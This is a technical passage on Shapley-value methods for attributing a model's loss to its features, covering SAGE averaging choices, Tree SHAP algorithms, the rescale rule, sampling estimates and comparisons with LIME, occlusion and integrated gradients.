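The argument for conditional averaging is that it links SAGE values to the information a feature gives about the label. Covert and colleagues prove that, for the best possible classifier under log loss, a feature's SAGE value with conditional averaging is a weighted average of how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the label, given each subset of the other features. For the best possible model under squared error, the same holds for the reduction in variance. These SAGE values are never negative. Marginal averaging loses this link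 and can give negative values, such as the −1 in the last table.

Conditional averaging can also reveal indirect reliance. A model that excludes race but uses postal code may still depend on race in effect. Marginal averaging gives race no credit, but conditional averaging can give it some. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible way to detect bias, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies. They also describe getting some of the benefits of both methods in their gene experiment by replacing the sparse model with an elastic net, a linear model whose training penalty favors sharing weight among correlated features. Because the elastic net spread weight across these features, marginal averaging spread the credit among them too.

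Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because each option has a serious fault. To show the fault in marginal averaging, they use a model with a third feature defined as $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. Filling in $x_3$ without regard to the other two almost always breaks that equation. The model's behavior on such inputs may be arbitrary but still affects the explanation. Someone could even design that behavior to make a biased model look fair. Explaining a loss adds another difficulty, because the output for an impossible patient is compared with the label of a real one.

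One objection to conditional averaging, besides the many distributions it requires, is that the result depends on which redundant features are in the list. Suppose the label is the product of two independent features, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model predicts it perfectly. Neither feature helps alone, but together they remove all the error, so each gets half the credit. Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. $A$ completes a pair unless it is added first, which happens in one third of the orders, so its share rises to 2/3, while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The copy added no information, yet it moved credit from $B$ to $A$. If $B$ were a protected characteristic, two audits of the same model could reach different conclusions because only one of them listed a proxy for it.

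Causal knowledge about the features can partly solve this problem. *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom and uses only the orderings that place causes before their effects. A pure copy then gets no credit if it is known to be an effect of the original. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orderings but calculates how setting one feature would change the others. The result matches marginal averaging if two features are correlated only because of a common cause, and conditional averaging if they influence each other. Both methods require causal knowledge that analysts often lack.

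Available software for attributing loss mostly uses marginal averaging. SAGE does so in practice, and Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeExplainer's option for explaining a loss treats features as independent. Covert and colleagues consider the resulting unrealistic inputs a defect and hope that later work will make the approximation unnecessary. Most published loss attributions are therefore best read as descriptions of the model, though strongly correlated features may distort them.

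### A minimal requirement for importance

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) judge importance measures by a different standard. Their minimal axiom requires a feature to have zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. They prove that SAGE with conditional averaging violates this axiom.

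In their example, two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6, and only the first affects the label. If the label equals the first feature and has variance 1, the second feature removes 0.36 of the squared error when used alone and nothing when added after the first. Its SAGE value is the average of these two amounts, 0.18, and the first feature gets the remaining 0.82. A scientist who assumed that every feature with a nonzero value affects the label would be wrong about the second feature.

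Two variants of SAGE pass. One is SAGE with marginal averaging, because the best possible model does not use a feature that adds nothing. The other is the surplus, the increase in expected loss when one feature is missing and all the others are known. Measuring how much a feature helps on its own fails for the same reason as SAGE with conditional averaging.

The result for marginal averaging depends on several assumptions, including that the model is ideal. If a trained model has picked up a useless feature, that feature may get a nonzero value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested this with 5,000 simulated examples and ten correlated features. The measures that pass in theory gave the useless feature they examined practically no importance, while those that fail gave it more. Their test on bicycle rental data is less convincing because nobody knows for certain that the feature they examined,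 the year, is useless. So they repeated the test with an artificial useless feature correlated with the real ones, and got the same pattern.

They also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out duplicates. With two duplicate features, each adds nothing once the other is known, so the requirement would give both zero importance even though together they determine the label. Near-copies are allowed, but their surplus can be close to zero for the same reason. If the correlation in the illustration were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the surplus of the feature that determines the label would be only about 0.02, whereas SAGE with conditional averaging would give the two features about 0.51 and 0.49. The requirement therefore suits a search for features with unique information but is a poor guide to which measurements could predict the label if others were unavailable.

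### Choosing which features to keep

Analysts often select features by keeping those with the highest Shapley values. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) question this practice in *Shapley values for feature selection*, using simple counterexamples in which the axioms conflict with the goal of feature selection. The axioms describe a fair division of credit among all the features, whereas selection requires a small set that works well together.

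Duplicate features show the conflict. Let the label be $X_1 + 0.6X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent with variance 1, and let $X_2$ again be a copy of $X_1$. If the model predicts perfectly, conditional averaging gives SAGE values of 0.5 to each copy and 0.36 to $X_3$. Keeping the top two features therefore means keeping both copies, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.36, while keeping one copy and $X_3$ would leave none. Symmetry causes this mistake by requiring equal scores for the copies, although the second adds nothing once the first is chosen. Marginal averaging avoids the mistake if the model uses only one copy, but not if it splits its weight equally between them.

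Feature selection methods return a set of features instead of a score for each. Covert and colleagues find that these methods satisfy counterparts of symmetry and dummy but apparently not of efficiency or linearity. The properties they satisfy are too weak to single out one method, so feature selection has no equivalent of the Shapley uniqueness theorem.

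## How loss attributions are computed

The Shapley formula uses all $2^M$ subsets of a model's $M$ features, which is practical only when $M$ is small. Lundberg and colleagues explained a model that forecasts kidney failure from 333 features, which have about $10^{100}$ subsets. Methods that compute loss attributions for models of that size either exploit the model's structure or estimate the average from a random sample of feature orders.

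### Tree SHAP for predictions

An example follows the splits of a decision tree down to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble's prediction is the sum of these numbers over its trees.

Tree SHAP, the main algorithm in TreeExplainer, computes exact prediction attributions for such models. To find the value of a feature subset in its game, one follows the explained example's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on a missing feature, one follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. Computing one subset's value this way takes a number of steps proportional to the number of leaves. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, repeating this for every subset and every feature takes $O(TLM2^M)$ steps.

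Tree SHAP gets the same result faster by sending all the subsets down the tree together. At each split, it records what fraction of the subsets continues along each branch, with a separate record for each subset size because a subset's Shapley weight depends on its size. At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature on the path in turn from the records to find the leaf's weight with and without that feature. In a tree of depth $D$, a path involves at most $D$ features, and removing one means updating up to $D$ records, so each leaf takes about $D^2$ steps. The total is $O(TLD^2)$. Lundberg and colleagues checked their program against the brute-force calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

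An older shortcut follows the example's path through the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. It is fast, but it uses only one order of features. In a tree that checks whether several conditions all hold, the conditions matter equally, yet the shortcut gives the most credit to the ones nearest the leaves.

"Exact" here means free of sampling error. The weighted average over branches is itself only an estimate of the conditional average.

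Tree SHAP explains an ensemble by adding up the attributions from its trees. As in the earlier example of two averaged models, this doesn't work for a loss, which depends on the trees' combined output. With a single tree, replacing the number in each leaf with the loss it would produce makes the tree output the loss. Merging an ensemble into one tree would allow the same replacement, but merging two trees with 1,000 leaves each can produce a million leaves, and the hospital model has 530 trees.

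### Independent Tree SHAP

Independent Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues built for losses, compares the explained example $x$ with one background example $b$ at a time. Missing features take their values from $b$ and the others keep their values from $x$, so each subset of features corresponds to one mixed example. Averaging the results over the background data gives attributions under marginal averaging.

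For each tree, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It sends $x$ and $b$ down the tree together for as long as they take the same branches.
2. Where they part, it follows both branches. On the branch that $x$ takes, the feature at that split has its value from $x$, and on the other branch it has its value from $b$. If the same feature comes up again further down, it keeps the value already chosen.
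3. At each leaf, it counts the distinct features at which the path divided, $V$, and how many of them have their values from $x$, $U$. If the leaf holds the number $w$, each feature with its value from $x$ gets $+\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}\,w$, and each feature with its value from $b$ gets $-\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}\,w$.
4. It adds up these amounts over all the leaves it reached.

Each fraction in step 3 is the share of possible feature orders in which a feature moves the mixed example into or out of the leaf. A mixed example reaches the leaf only if all $U$ features are known and the other $V-U$ are missing. One of the $U$ features moves the example into the leaf if it becomes known after the rest of the $U$ and before any of the $V-U$. One of the $V-U$ features moves the example out of the leaf if it becomes known after all $U$ and before the rest of the $V-U$.

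For example, suppose a tree forecasts 80 minutes for any operation other than heart surgery, 140 minutes for heart surgery on a patient aged 60 or under, and 200 minutes for heart surgery on an older patient. The operation to explain is heart surgery on a 70-year-old, and the background example is a knee operation on a 40-year-old. The two follow different branches at the first split, on procedure, and their ages would also send them down different branches at the age split on the heart surgery side.

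| Leaf | Values from the explained operation | Values from the background example | Added for procedure | Added for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | Procedure | −80 | 0 |
| 140 | Procedure | Age | +70 | −70 |
| 200 | Procedure and age | None | +100 | +100 |
| Total | | | +90 | +30 |

The two attributions add up to 120 minutes, the difference between the forecasts of 200 and 80.

The algorithm passes running totals up the tree, so it does only a fixed amount of work at each node. Its running time is therefore $O(TRL)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $R$ background examples. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background examples. The trees in their hospital model have a depth of at most 10, and so at most 1,024 leaves each. Ignoring constant factors, explaining one operation takes up to about 109 million steps, compared with 54 million for Tree SHAP.

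### The rescale rule

The steps above still explain the prediction. The rescale rule converts the result into loss attributions by multiplying each prediction attribution by the change in the loss per unit change in the prediction. If $\phi_i(b)$ is feature $i$'s prediction attribution against the background example $b$, its loss attribution is

$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}}(b) = \phi_i(b) \times \frac{\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(b), y)}{f(x) - f(b)} .$$

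The algorithm applies the rule separately to each background example and then averages the results. It must average last because the multiplier depends on $f(b)$.

The rule comes from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that explains neural networks layer by layer. In their paper on series of models, Chen and colleagues extend it to any chain in which the outputs of one model are the inputs of the next. Their method, DeepSHAP, starts from the final output and works backward, dividing the credit each model receives among that model's inputs. A loss is one more function at the end of the chain. For a neural network, the prediction attributions are already approximate because DeepSHAP applies the rule at every layer.

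The rule's loss attributions always add up to the change in the loss, because the prediction attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, which cancels the denominator. The close match in SHAP's census demonstration is therefore not evidence that the individual attributions are right.

TreeExplainer's attributions are exact for predictions but not for loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule is exact if every function in the chain is linear, but losses such as squared error and log loss are nonlinear. Lundberg and colleagues also describe this step as an approximation.

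### How close the rule comes to the exact values

The rule effectively replaces the loss curve between the two predictions with a straight line, so every feature gets the same multiplier. An exact calculation uses different parts of the curve depending on which features are already known.

The rule is easy to compare with the exact values when the model adds two contributions. The table uses one background example whose features are all zero. For log loss, the contributions sum to the log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale on which boosted-tree classifiers usually add their trees' outputs. The event happened, so the label is 1 and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$.

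| Loss | Contributions to the prediction | Exact loss attributions | Rescale rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, label 1 | +1 and −2 | −3 and +6 | −3 and +6 |
| Log loss, label 1 | +1 and −2 | −0.597 and +1.217 | −0.620 and +1.240 |
| Log loss, label 1 | +6 and −2 | −1.400 and +0.725 | −1.012 and +0.337 |
| Log loss, label 1 | +3 and −3 | −1.5 and +1.5 | 0 and 0 |

The first row is the running example. For squared error, the multiplier simplifies to $(f(b) - y) + (f(x) - y)$, the same factor that gave the exact loss attributions of an additive model earlier. In the second row, the rule is off by only 0.023 for each feature. In the third row, the model gives the event a probability of 0.98. The loss curve is almost flat there but steep at the lower log-odds that the exact calculation also uses, so the rule understates the increase in loss from the second feature by more than half.

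Even for squared error, the rule can give the wrong sign when features interact. Suppose the heart operation in the earlier example took 150 minutes. The squared error is 4,900 for a forecast of 80 minutes, 100 for 140 and 2,500 for 200. Adding age first leaves the loss unchanged, and adding it second raises the loss from 100 to 2,500. Its exact loss attribution is the average of these changes, +1,200, which leaves −3,600 for the procedure. The rule instead multiplies the prediction attributions of +90 and +30 by −2,400/120, or −20, which gives −1,800 for the procedure and −600 for age. The negative value wrongly indicates that age reduced the error, although age pushed the forecast well past the true time.

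The multiplier differs from one background example to the next, so some of these errors may cancel in the average, but nothing guarantees it.

Chen and colleagues show that the rule amounts to treating all the features as one group, computing the group's effect exactly, and dividing it in proportion to the contributions. DeepLIFT also has a finer rule, which separates the features that raise the sum from those that lower it and computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. This rule would give the exact answer in every row of the table, because each group would contain one feature. More groups would improve the approximation further, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number. Chen and colleagues describe these groupings for a non-linear function of a weighted sum, but an ensemble of trees generally isn't a weighted sum of its features.

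### When the two predictions are equal

In the last row of the table, the contributions cancel, so the explained example and the background example have the same prediction and the same loss. The rule then divides zero by zero. DeepSHAP sets the result to 0, so both features get an attribution of 0, although their exact loss attributions are −1.5 and +1.5. The same thing happens with squared error. If the contributions are +3 and −3 and the label is 1, the exact values are −6 and +6, but the rule gives 0 and 0. This case is an exception to the rule being exact for additive models under squared error.

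Using the slope of the loss curve as the multiplier would fix both cases. The slope is −1/2 for the log loss and −2 for the squared error, which gives the exact values. The rule fails this way only when the predictions are exactly equal. For example, with log loss and contributions of +3 and −2.99, the rule gives loss attributions of about −1.50 and +1.49.

Many ties are harmless. If two examples reach the same leaf in every tree, any mixture of them does too, so all the prediction attributions are zero. A tie matters only when the examples reach different leaves whose values add up to the same total, which is more likely in small models with few distinct outputs. With 200 background examples, a single harmful tie affects only one of the 200 terms in the average.

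The SHAP reference documentation does not specify which multiplier the software uses for a tie. Checking the sum of the attributions cannot identify it, because attributions that add up to zero still do when multiplied by any number. One could test this directly by building a model from two one-split trees that contribute +3 and −3, explaining its log loss against one all-zero background example, and comparing the resulting attributions with −1.5 and +1.5.

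### Sampling methods for any model

Sampling methods work with any function they can evaluate, so they do not need the rescale rule. To explain a loss, one applies them to $g(x) = \ell(f(x), y)$ instead of the model $f$, with $y$ fixed at the label of the example being explained.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, often called IME, draws a random order of the features and a random background example. Features before feature $i$ in the order take their values from the explained example, and features after it take theirs from the background example. The method records how much $g$ changes when feature $i$ switches from its background value to its value in the explained example. The average of many of these changes approaches the exact loss attribution in the game that averages the losses. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear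 regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Computing the loss of the average prediction takes more work, because one has to average many predictions for each subset first. If one averages $n$ independent predictions, the squared error is on average too high by their variance divided by $n$.

Sampling, however, makes the estimates noisy. In the running example with an all-zero background example, revealing $x_1$ changes the squared error by −1 in one order and by −5 in the other, so the average over $n$ random orders has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 orders, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,600.

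Lundberg and colleagues measured how much computing time sampling takes when explaining predictions. To keep the relative noise constant, they had to increase the number of samples in proportion to the number of features. For the kidney model, they aimed for a standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest attribution. Meeting that target for all the explanations in their study would have taken almost two days of processor time, or more than three years for interaction values, which also measure the effects of pairs of features. These estimates used only one background example, which makes sampling faster but less accurate. Computing a loss from a prediction takes almost no extra time, so each sample should take about as long for loss attributions. One version of IME takes more samples for the noisiest features, which reduces the largest errors but can introduce bias.

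In the survey-based model of mortality that Chen and colleagues studied, DeepSHAP computed loss attributions about a hundred times faster than the sampling methods and performed similarly in tests that hide features. More computing reduces the error of a sampling method but not that of DeepSHAP's rescale rule. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule to the whole dataset and then use sampling to check the examples on which a conclusion depends. For a model with ten features, one can compute the exact values, because 1,024 subsets and 200 background examples require about 205,000 evaluations for each explained example. Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting a method that satisfies the axioms run to completion, or using an inherently interpretable model.

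### What the software supports

To explain a loss in SHAP, an analyst sets the model output to "log_loss" and supplies the labels along with the examples. The option works only with marginal averaging, so it also requires background data. Without it, SHAP defaults to Tree SHAP's weighted average over branches, which does not support losses. The documentation does not list the loss functions that the option covers.

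SHAP can divide a prediction attribution into the feature's own effect and its interactions with other features, but it cannot yet do this for losses. When it explains the raw output of the trees, it automatically checks that the attributions add up, but anyone explaining a loss has to check the sum separately. SHAP can explain a classifier's probability instead of its log-odds. Chen and colleagues use the rescale rule for that conversion too, so attributions for probabilities can have the same kind of error.

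SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background examples and notes that the running time grows in proportion to their number. A small background sample also adds noise. In the running example, where the model is $x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(1, -2)$ and the label is 1, comparison with a background example $(b_1, b_2)$ gives $x_1$ a loss attribution of

$$(1 - b_1)(b_1 + b_2 - 3).$$

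The average over the population is −4, as before. But if the features are normally distributed, the values for single background examples have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the standard error is about 0.32 with 200 background examples and 0.14 with 1,000. Analysts usually compare every explained example with the same background data, so averaging the attributions over a month of operations does not remove all of this error.

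SHAP may also use less background data than the analyst supplied. According to its *Release notes*, version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a message when this happens. Users of earlier versions could easily have missed the reduction.

Newer algorithms can explain the predictions of tree ensembles faster. Another Python package, shapiq, has one called QuadratureTreeSHAP for weighted averages over branches. For marginal averaging, shapiq can use an algorithm called Woodelf once the number of explained examples times the number of background examples reaches 100,000 (for example, 500 explained examples and 200 background examples). However, the documentation for shapiq's tree explainer lists no settings for labels or a loss.

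The rescale rule cannot always be applied to the output of a faster algorithm. It requires separate prediction attributions for each background example, because each example has its own multiplier. An algorithm that saves time by processing all the background data together may return only the average attributions, which are not enough to recover the separate values.

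## How loss attribution compares with other local explanation methods

LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients are alternatives to Shapley values for explaining a single prediction, and each can also explain a loss. The four methods differ in how they handle missing information and in whether their attributions add up to the whole change in the loss.

### Three choices behind each method

Many explanation methods remove features from an example and record how the model's behavior changes. Covert and colleagues show that three choices define any such method:

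1. How it removes features, for example by setting them to zero or by averaging over other values.
2. Which behavior of the model it explains, such as a prediction or a loss.
3. How it summarizes the results for different subsets of features, usually as one number per feature.

The choices are independent, so recombining them could create more than 60 new methods. The table gives the choices for six existing ones.

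| Method | How it removes features | Behavior it explains | How it summarizes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal averaging | Prediction | Shapley values |
| LossSHAP | Conditional averaging | Loss on one example | Shapley values |
| LIME | Default values (images) or random replacements (tables) | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Change when one feature is missing |
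| CXPlain | Zeros | Loss on one example | Change when one feature is missing |
| Permutation test | Marginal averaging | Average loss over a dataset | Change when one feature is missing |

Explaining a loss instead of a prediction changes only the second choice, which is the quantity to explain. LossSHAP is SHAP with conditional averaging applied to a loss, and CXPlain summarizes a loss the way occlusion summarizes a prediction. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and records how much the average loss rises, so it gives a global explanation.

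For methods that remove features by averaging, this framework uses the loss of the average prediction. The average of the losses also fits if one treats the loss, with the label fixed, as the function to explain. Permutation tests normally average the losses, because they compute a separate loss for each shuffled value.

### Occlusion and CXPlain

Occlusion sets one feature to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and attributes the change in the output to that feature. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in 2014 for images, where it can also hide a whole patch of pixels. It needs one extra run of the model per feature, far fewer than an exact Shapley value requires. Applied to a loss, it gives the difference between the actual loss and the loss with that feature set to zero.

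CXPlain calculates such differences for many examples and then trains a second model to predict them, which makes explaining a new example very fast. If the second model sees only the new example's features, it can only estimate the expected loss attributions, because the actual ones depend on the label.

Zero can be an arbitrary value, so using each feature's mean is often more sensible. For a linear model, using the means gives exactly the loss of the average prediction under marginal averaging, but not the average of the losses.

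Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so it has the weakness shown in the earlier "1 OR 1" example. This is a particular problem when searching for the cause of an error. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong procedure in two fields, and either field alone would produce the same bad forecast. Removing one field leaves the error unchanged, so occlusion attributes none of the error to either field.

### LIME

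LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the behavior of a complex one around a single example. It makes many altered copies of the example, each with a random subset of features removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for the additive model that best matches the outputs. With unlimited copies, its attributions are the numbers $b_1, \dots, b_d$ that minimize

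$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(b_1, \dots, b_d).$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ remain, and $\pi(S)$ is the weight of that subset. The penalty $\Omega$ often pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Replacing $v(S)$ with the loss for the same subset gives an explanation of the loss.

The weights matter a great deal. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, several other methods are special cases of LIME:

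- If only the full set and the sets missing one feature have any weight, the coefficients are the attributions from occlusion.
- One particular set of weights, the one Kernel SHAP uses, gives Shapley values.
- Equal weights give Banzhaf values, another rule from game theory, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over all subsets equally.

Banzhaf values generally do not add up to the total, but if an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature gets the sum of their separate values. This could help when it is unclear whether, say, the day and the hour of an operation should count as one feature or two.

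For tabular data, LIME removes a categorical feature by replacing its value with a different one chosen at random, so a yes-or-no feature flips. Because the result still depends on the original value, Covert and colleagues argue that LIME does not fully remove the feature.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, does not remove features at all. It moves all of them together in a straight line from a baseline example $x'$ to the explained example $x$. At each point it measures the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and it adds up the effects:

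$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that papers on this method call completeness. To explain a loss, one replaces $f(x)$ with $\ell(f(x), y)$ and keeps the label $y$ fixed, so the attributions add up to the change in loss from $x'$ to $x$.

For a linear model, this method gives the same loss attributions as the rescale rule, because the prediction changes at a constant rate along the line and every feature's attribution covers the same stretch of the loss curve. It therefore shares the rule's errors, except when the two predictions are equal. In that case, the prediction stays constant along the line, so the method uses the slope of the loss curve at that prediction, which gives the exact values.

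Integrated gradients needs a model with useful slopes. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients therefore cannot explain a decision tree, which rules out using it on the hospital model.

The baseline also matters, because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit, for a loss as well as for a prediction. Chen and colleagues showed this effect with an image classifier. With a single all-black image as the baseline, DeepLIFT gave little credit to black pixels, even in pictures of black objects. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as baselines gave those pixels much more credit. The researchers found the same bias in integrated gradients and IME.

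Even a large set of background examples reflects a choice of comparison group. The same researchers explained a model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex stood out against the general population, but when he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. For a loss explanation, changing the comparison group would also change the base value, so an analyst should use the same group when comparing errors across months.

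### One loss divided four ways

The running example shows how the methods differ on a loss. Each missing feature is set to its mean of 0, which is also the baseline for integrated gradients. The squared error is then 1 with no features known, 0 with only $x_1$, 9 with only $x_2$ and 4 with both. For LIME, the table uses no penalty and weights of 1 for the empty set, 2 for each single feature and 4 for the pair, because LIME usually gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

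| Method | Prediction attributions | Loss attributions | Sum of loss attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +1 and −2 | −3 and +6 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | +1 and −2 | −3 and +6 | 3 |
| LIME | +1 and −2 | −3.67 and +5.33 | 1.67 |
| Occlusion | +1 and −2 | −5 and +4 | −1 |

All four methods give the same attributions for the prediction because the model only adds its features. Their attributions for the loss differ because squared error makes the features interact, so how much $x_1$ reduces the error depends on whether $x_2$ has already increased it.

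The loss rose by 3, from 1 to 4, and only the Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to exactly that amount. Occlusion's attributions have a negative sum, as if the features had reduced the error overall. CXPlain and permutation tests use the same summary as occlusion and have the same limitation. An exact total matters when accounting for an error, such as measuring how much of a month's loss came from one feature, but is less important for finding a few suspicious features. Here, however, occlusion also ranks the features differently, putting $x_1$ first while the other methods put $x_2$ first.

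### Hiding features in a mortality model

An ablation test hides features in the order an explanation ranks them and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Such a test on a mortality model produced the earlier finding that hiding features with positive loss attributions lowers the loss, while hiding features by their prediction attributions raises it.

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 people from the training data and ranked each person's features. They then replaced the features one at a time with their means and measured the average loss after each step. One version of the test started with the most positive attributions and the other with the most negative.

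Hiding the features with negative loss attributions raised the loss far more than hiding features chosen by their prediction attributions did. Compared with loss attributions from IME, Kernel SHAP and LIME, DeepSHAP's were the best at finding features that lowered the loss and close to the best at finding those that raised it. DeepSHAP was also about a hundred times faster than the other methods.

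This is good evidence that DeepSHAP is useful for ranking features, but weaker evidence that its values are accurate. The test uses only the order of the attributions, so it cannot detect errors in size that don't change the order. Where DeepSHAP did better than IME and Kernel SHAP, either those methods had taken too few samples or the test measures something other than closeness to the Shapley values. The test is also limited by its use of training examples, on which a model usually makes smaller errors than on new cases.

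The researchers also ran a smaller test on one feature, blood lead level. Its loss attributions were much higher in later survey years than in the training data. They selected the ten people with the highest attributions in each period and replaced their lead levels with the average. This affected the loss more in the later period, which supports the attributions. However, they had chosen these people because lead appeared to increase their loss, so the result is weak evidence about everyone else.

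### TreeExplainer's benchmark

The largest set of tests in this literature covers explanations of predictions, not losses. In it, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods using 21 metrics, three types of model and three datasets (the kidney data and two synthetic ones).

Eighteen of the metrics are ablation tests, one for each combination of three options:

- The test either keeps the top-ranked features and hides the rest, or hides the top-ranked features.
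- It ranks features by the most positive, the most negative or the largest absolute attributions.
- It replaces hidden features with their means, with values from random training examples, or with values estimated from the features that remain.

For each masking metric, the researchers varied the fraction of features kept or hidden, measured the output at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. They averaged the curves over 100 test examples for each of ten models trained on different splits of the data. The other three metrics were running time, whether the attributions add up to the prediction, and whether the method guarantees consistency.

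TreeExplainer did best overall on all three datasets. Global importance scores did much worse on many metrics when used in place of local explanations.

The benchmark favors TreeExplainer in some ways. The same researchers designed both, and two of the metrics reward properties that TreeExplainer has by definition. The published chart scales each metric from the worst method to the best, so it shows which method scored best but not by how much. The tests that estimate hidden values from the remaining features avoid unrealistic examples, but the researchers acknowledge that these tests favor methods that give credit to correlated features.

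Six metrics come closer to loss attribution because they measure the model's accuracy. But they rank features by the absolute size of their prediction attributions, so a feature with a large attribution ranks near the top whether it made the prediction better or worse. A high score on these metrics shows that an explanation finds influential features, but not that it identifies which ones cause errors.

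### The user study

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether Shapley values match human intuition. They asked 33 people in the United States to explain a "sickness score" computed by simple decision trees. Four versions of the score combined fever and cough in different ways, and none depended on headache. For each version, participants divided the scores of three imaginary patients among fever, cough and headache.

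In one version, fever and cough add 2 points each, and having both adds another 6. A patient with both has a score of 10, and Shapley values assign 5 to each symptom. The Shapley-based methods matched the participants' consensus in all twelve scenarios. The older shortcut, which follows only the example's path through the tree, differed from the consensus in several.

The scenarios were fairly easy, however. If nobody in the healthy comparison group had a fever or a cough, then there is nothing to explain for a patient with neither symptom, and the cough accounts for the whole difference for a patient with only a cough. For a patient with both, the symptoms play equal roles and should get equal shares. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property are therefore enough to determine all twelve answers. The study suggests that people find these three properties natural, but it does not test whether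 they would agree with Shapley values in less symmetrical cases.

It also did not test how people would divide an error, and intuitions about that may be less clear. In the earlier example, two features moved a prediction by +1 and −1 and left it exactly right, so both loss attributions were zero. Some people might instead say that the first feature caused an error and the second corrected it.

### Disagreement between methods

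For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagree. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs. They rarely compared the values, because different methods use different scales.

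The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. They applied the measures to six explanation methods and four datasets and found that disagreement was common across different kinds of models and data. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

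Explanation methods can also disagree about the loss, and may disagree more than they do about predictions. In the running example, Shapley values and occlusion agree completely about the prediction but pick different top features for the loss, so their feature agreement for the loss at $k = 1$ is 0. Loss attribution also adds a new source of disagreement, because computing the loss before rather than after averaging can change the sign of an attribution. Krishna and colleagues studied only explanations of predictions, so how often such disagreements occur in practice is an open question.

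One reply is that the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated choices, such as the baseline or the treatment of missing features, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The reply is persuasive when an analyst knows which question to ask, but many of the data scientists in the study apparently did not. A report of loss attributions should also include the loss function and whether averaging was done before or after computing the loss.

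*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanations from different methods disagree less, with a setting that controls how much. This makes the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Models built to mislead

Another objection is that a dishonest developer can manipulate the explanations from LIME and SHAP to make a biased model look fair, as Slack and colleagues showed in work cited by Krishna and colleagues. Both methods run the model on altered examples that often don't resemble real data. The developer can build a model that recognizes these examples and ignores race on them, but still uses race to judge real applicants.

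Loss attributions with marginal averaging have the same weakness. The developer cannot disguise the loss on a real example, or the predictions for the background examples that determine the base value. But the values for the other feature subsets come from inputs that mix the real example with a background example. With ten features, up to 1,022 of the 1,024 subsets produce such mixtures for each background example. The developer can therefore change how the explanation divides the loss among the features without changing the total.

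If the distributions are estimated well, conditional averaging makes this kind of deception harder because it avoids unrealistic examples. An auditor can also compare the average loss for different groups of real people, which requires no altered examples. The threat is much smaller for a hospital examining its own model, since nobody there has a reason to deceive the analysts.

### Attributions and what-if questions

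People often use attributions to guess what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this can fail badly. Its main result concerns methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model has no interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. For even moderately flexible classes of models, nobody can conclude from such attributions that their guesses will beat random ones without strong further assumptions about the data or how the model learns. (Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that no method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.)

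Suppose a model whose only feature is age forecasts 60 minutes for a 40-year-old, 100 minutes for a 70-year-old and 90 minutes for a 75-year-old. With the 40-year-old as the baseline, the 70-year-old's age must get an attribution of +40 minutes, because completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference between the two forecasts. Yet adding five years to the 70-year-old's age would shorten the forecast, so the positive attribution doesn't show that a higher age means a longer forecast.

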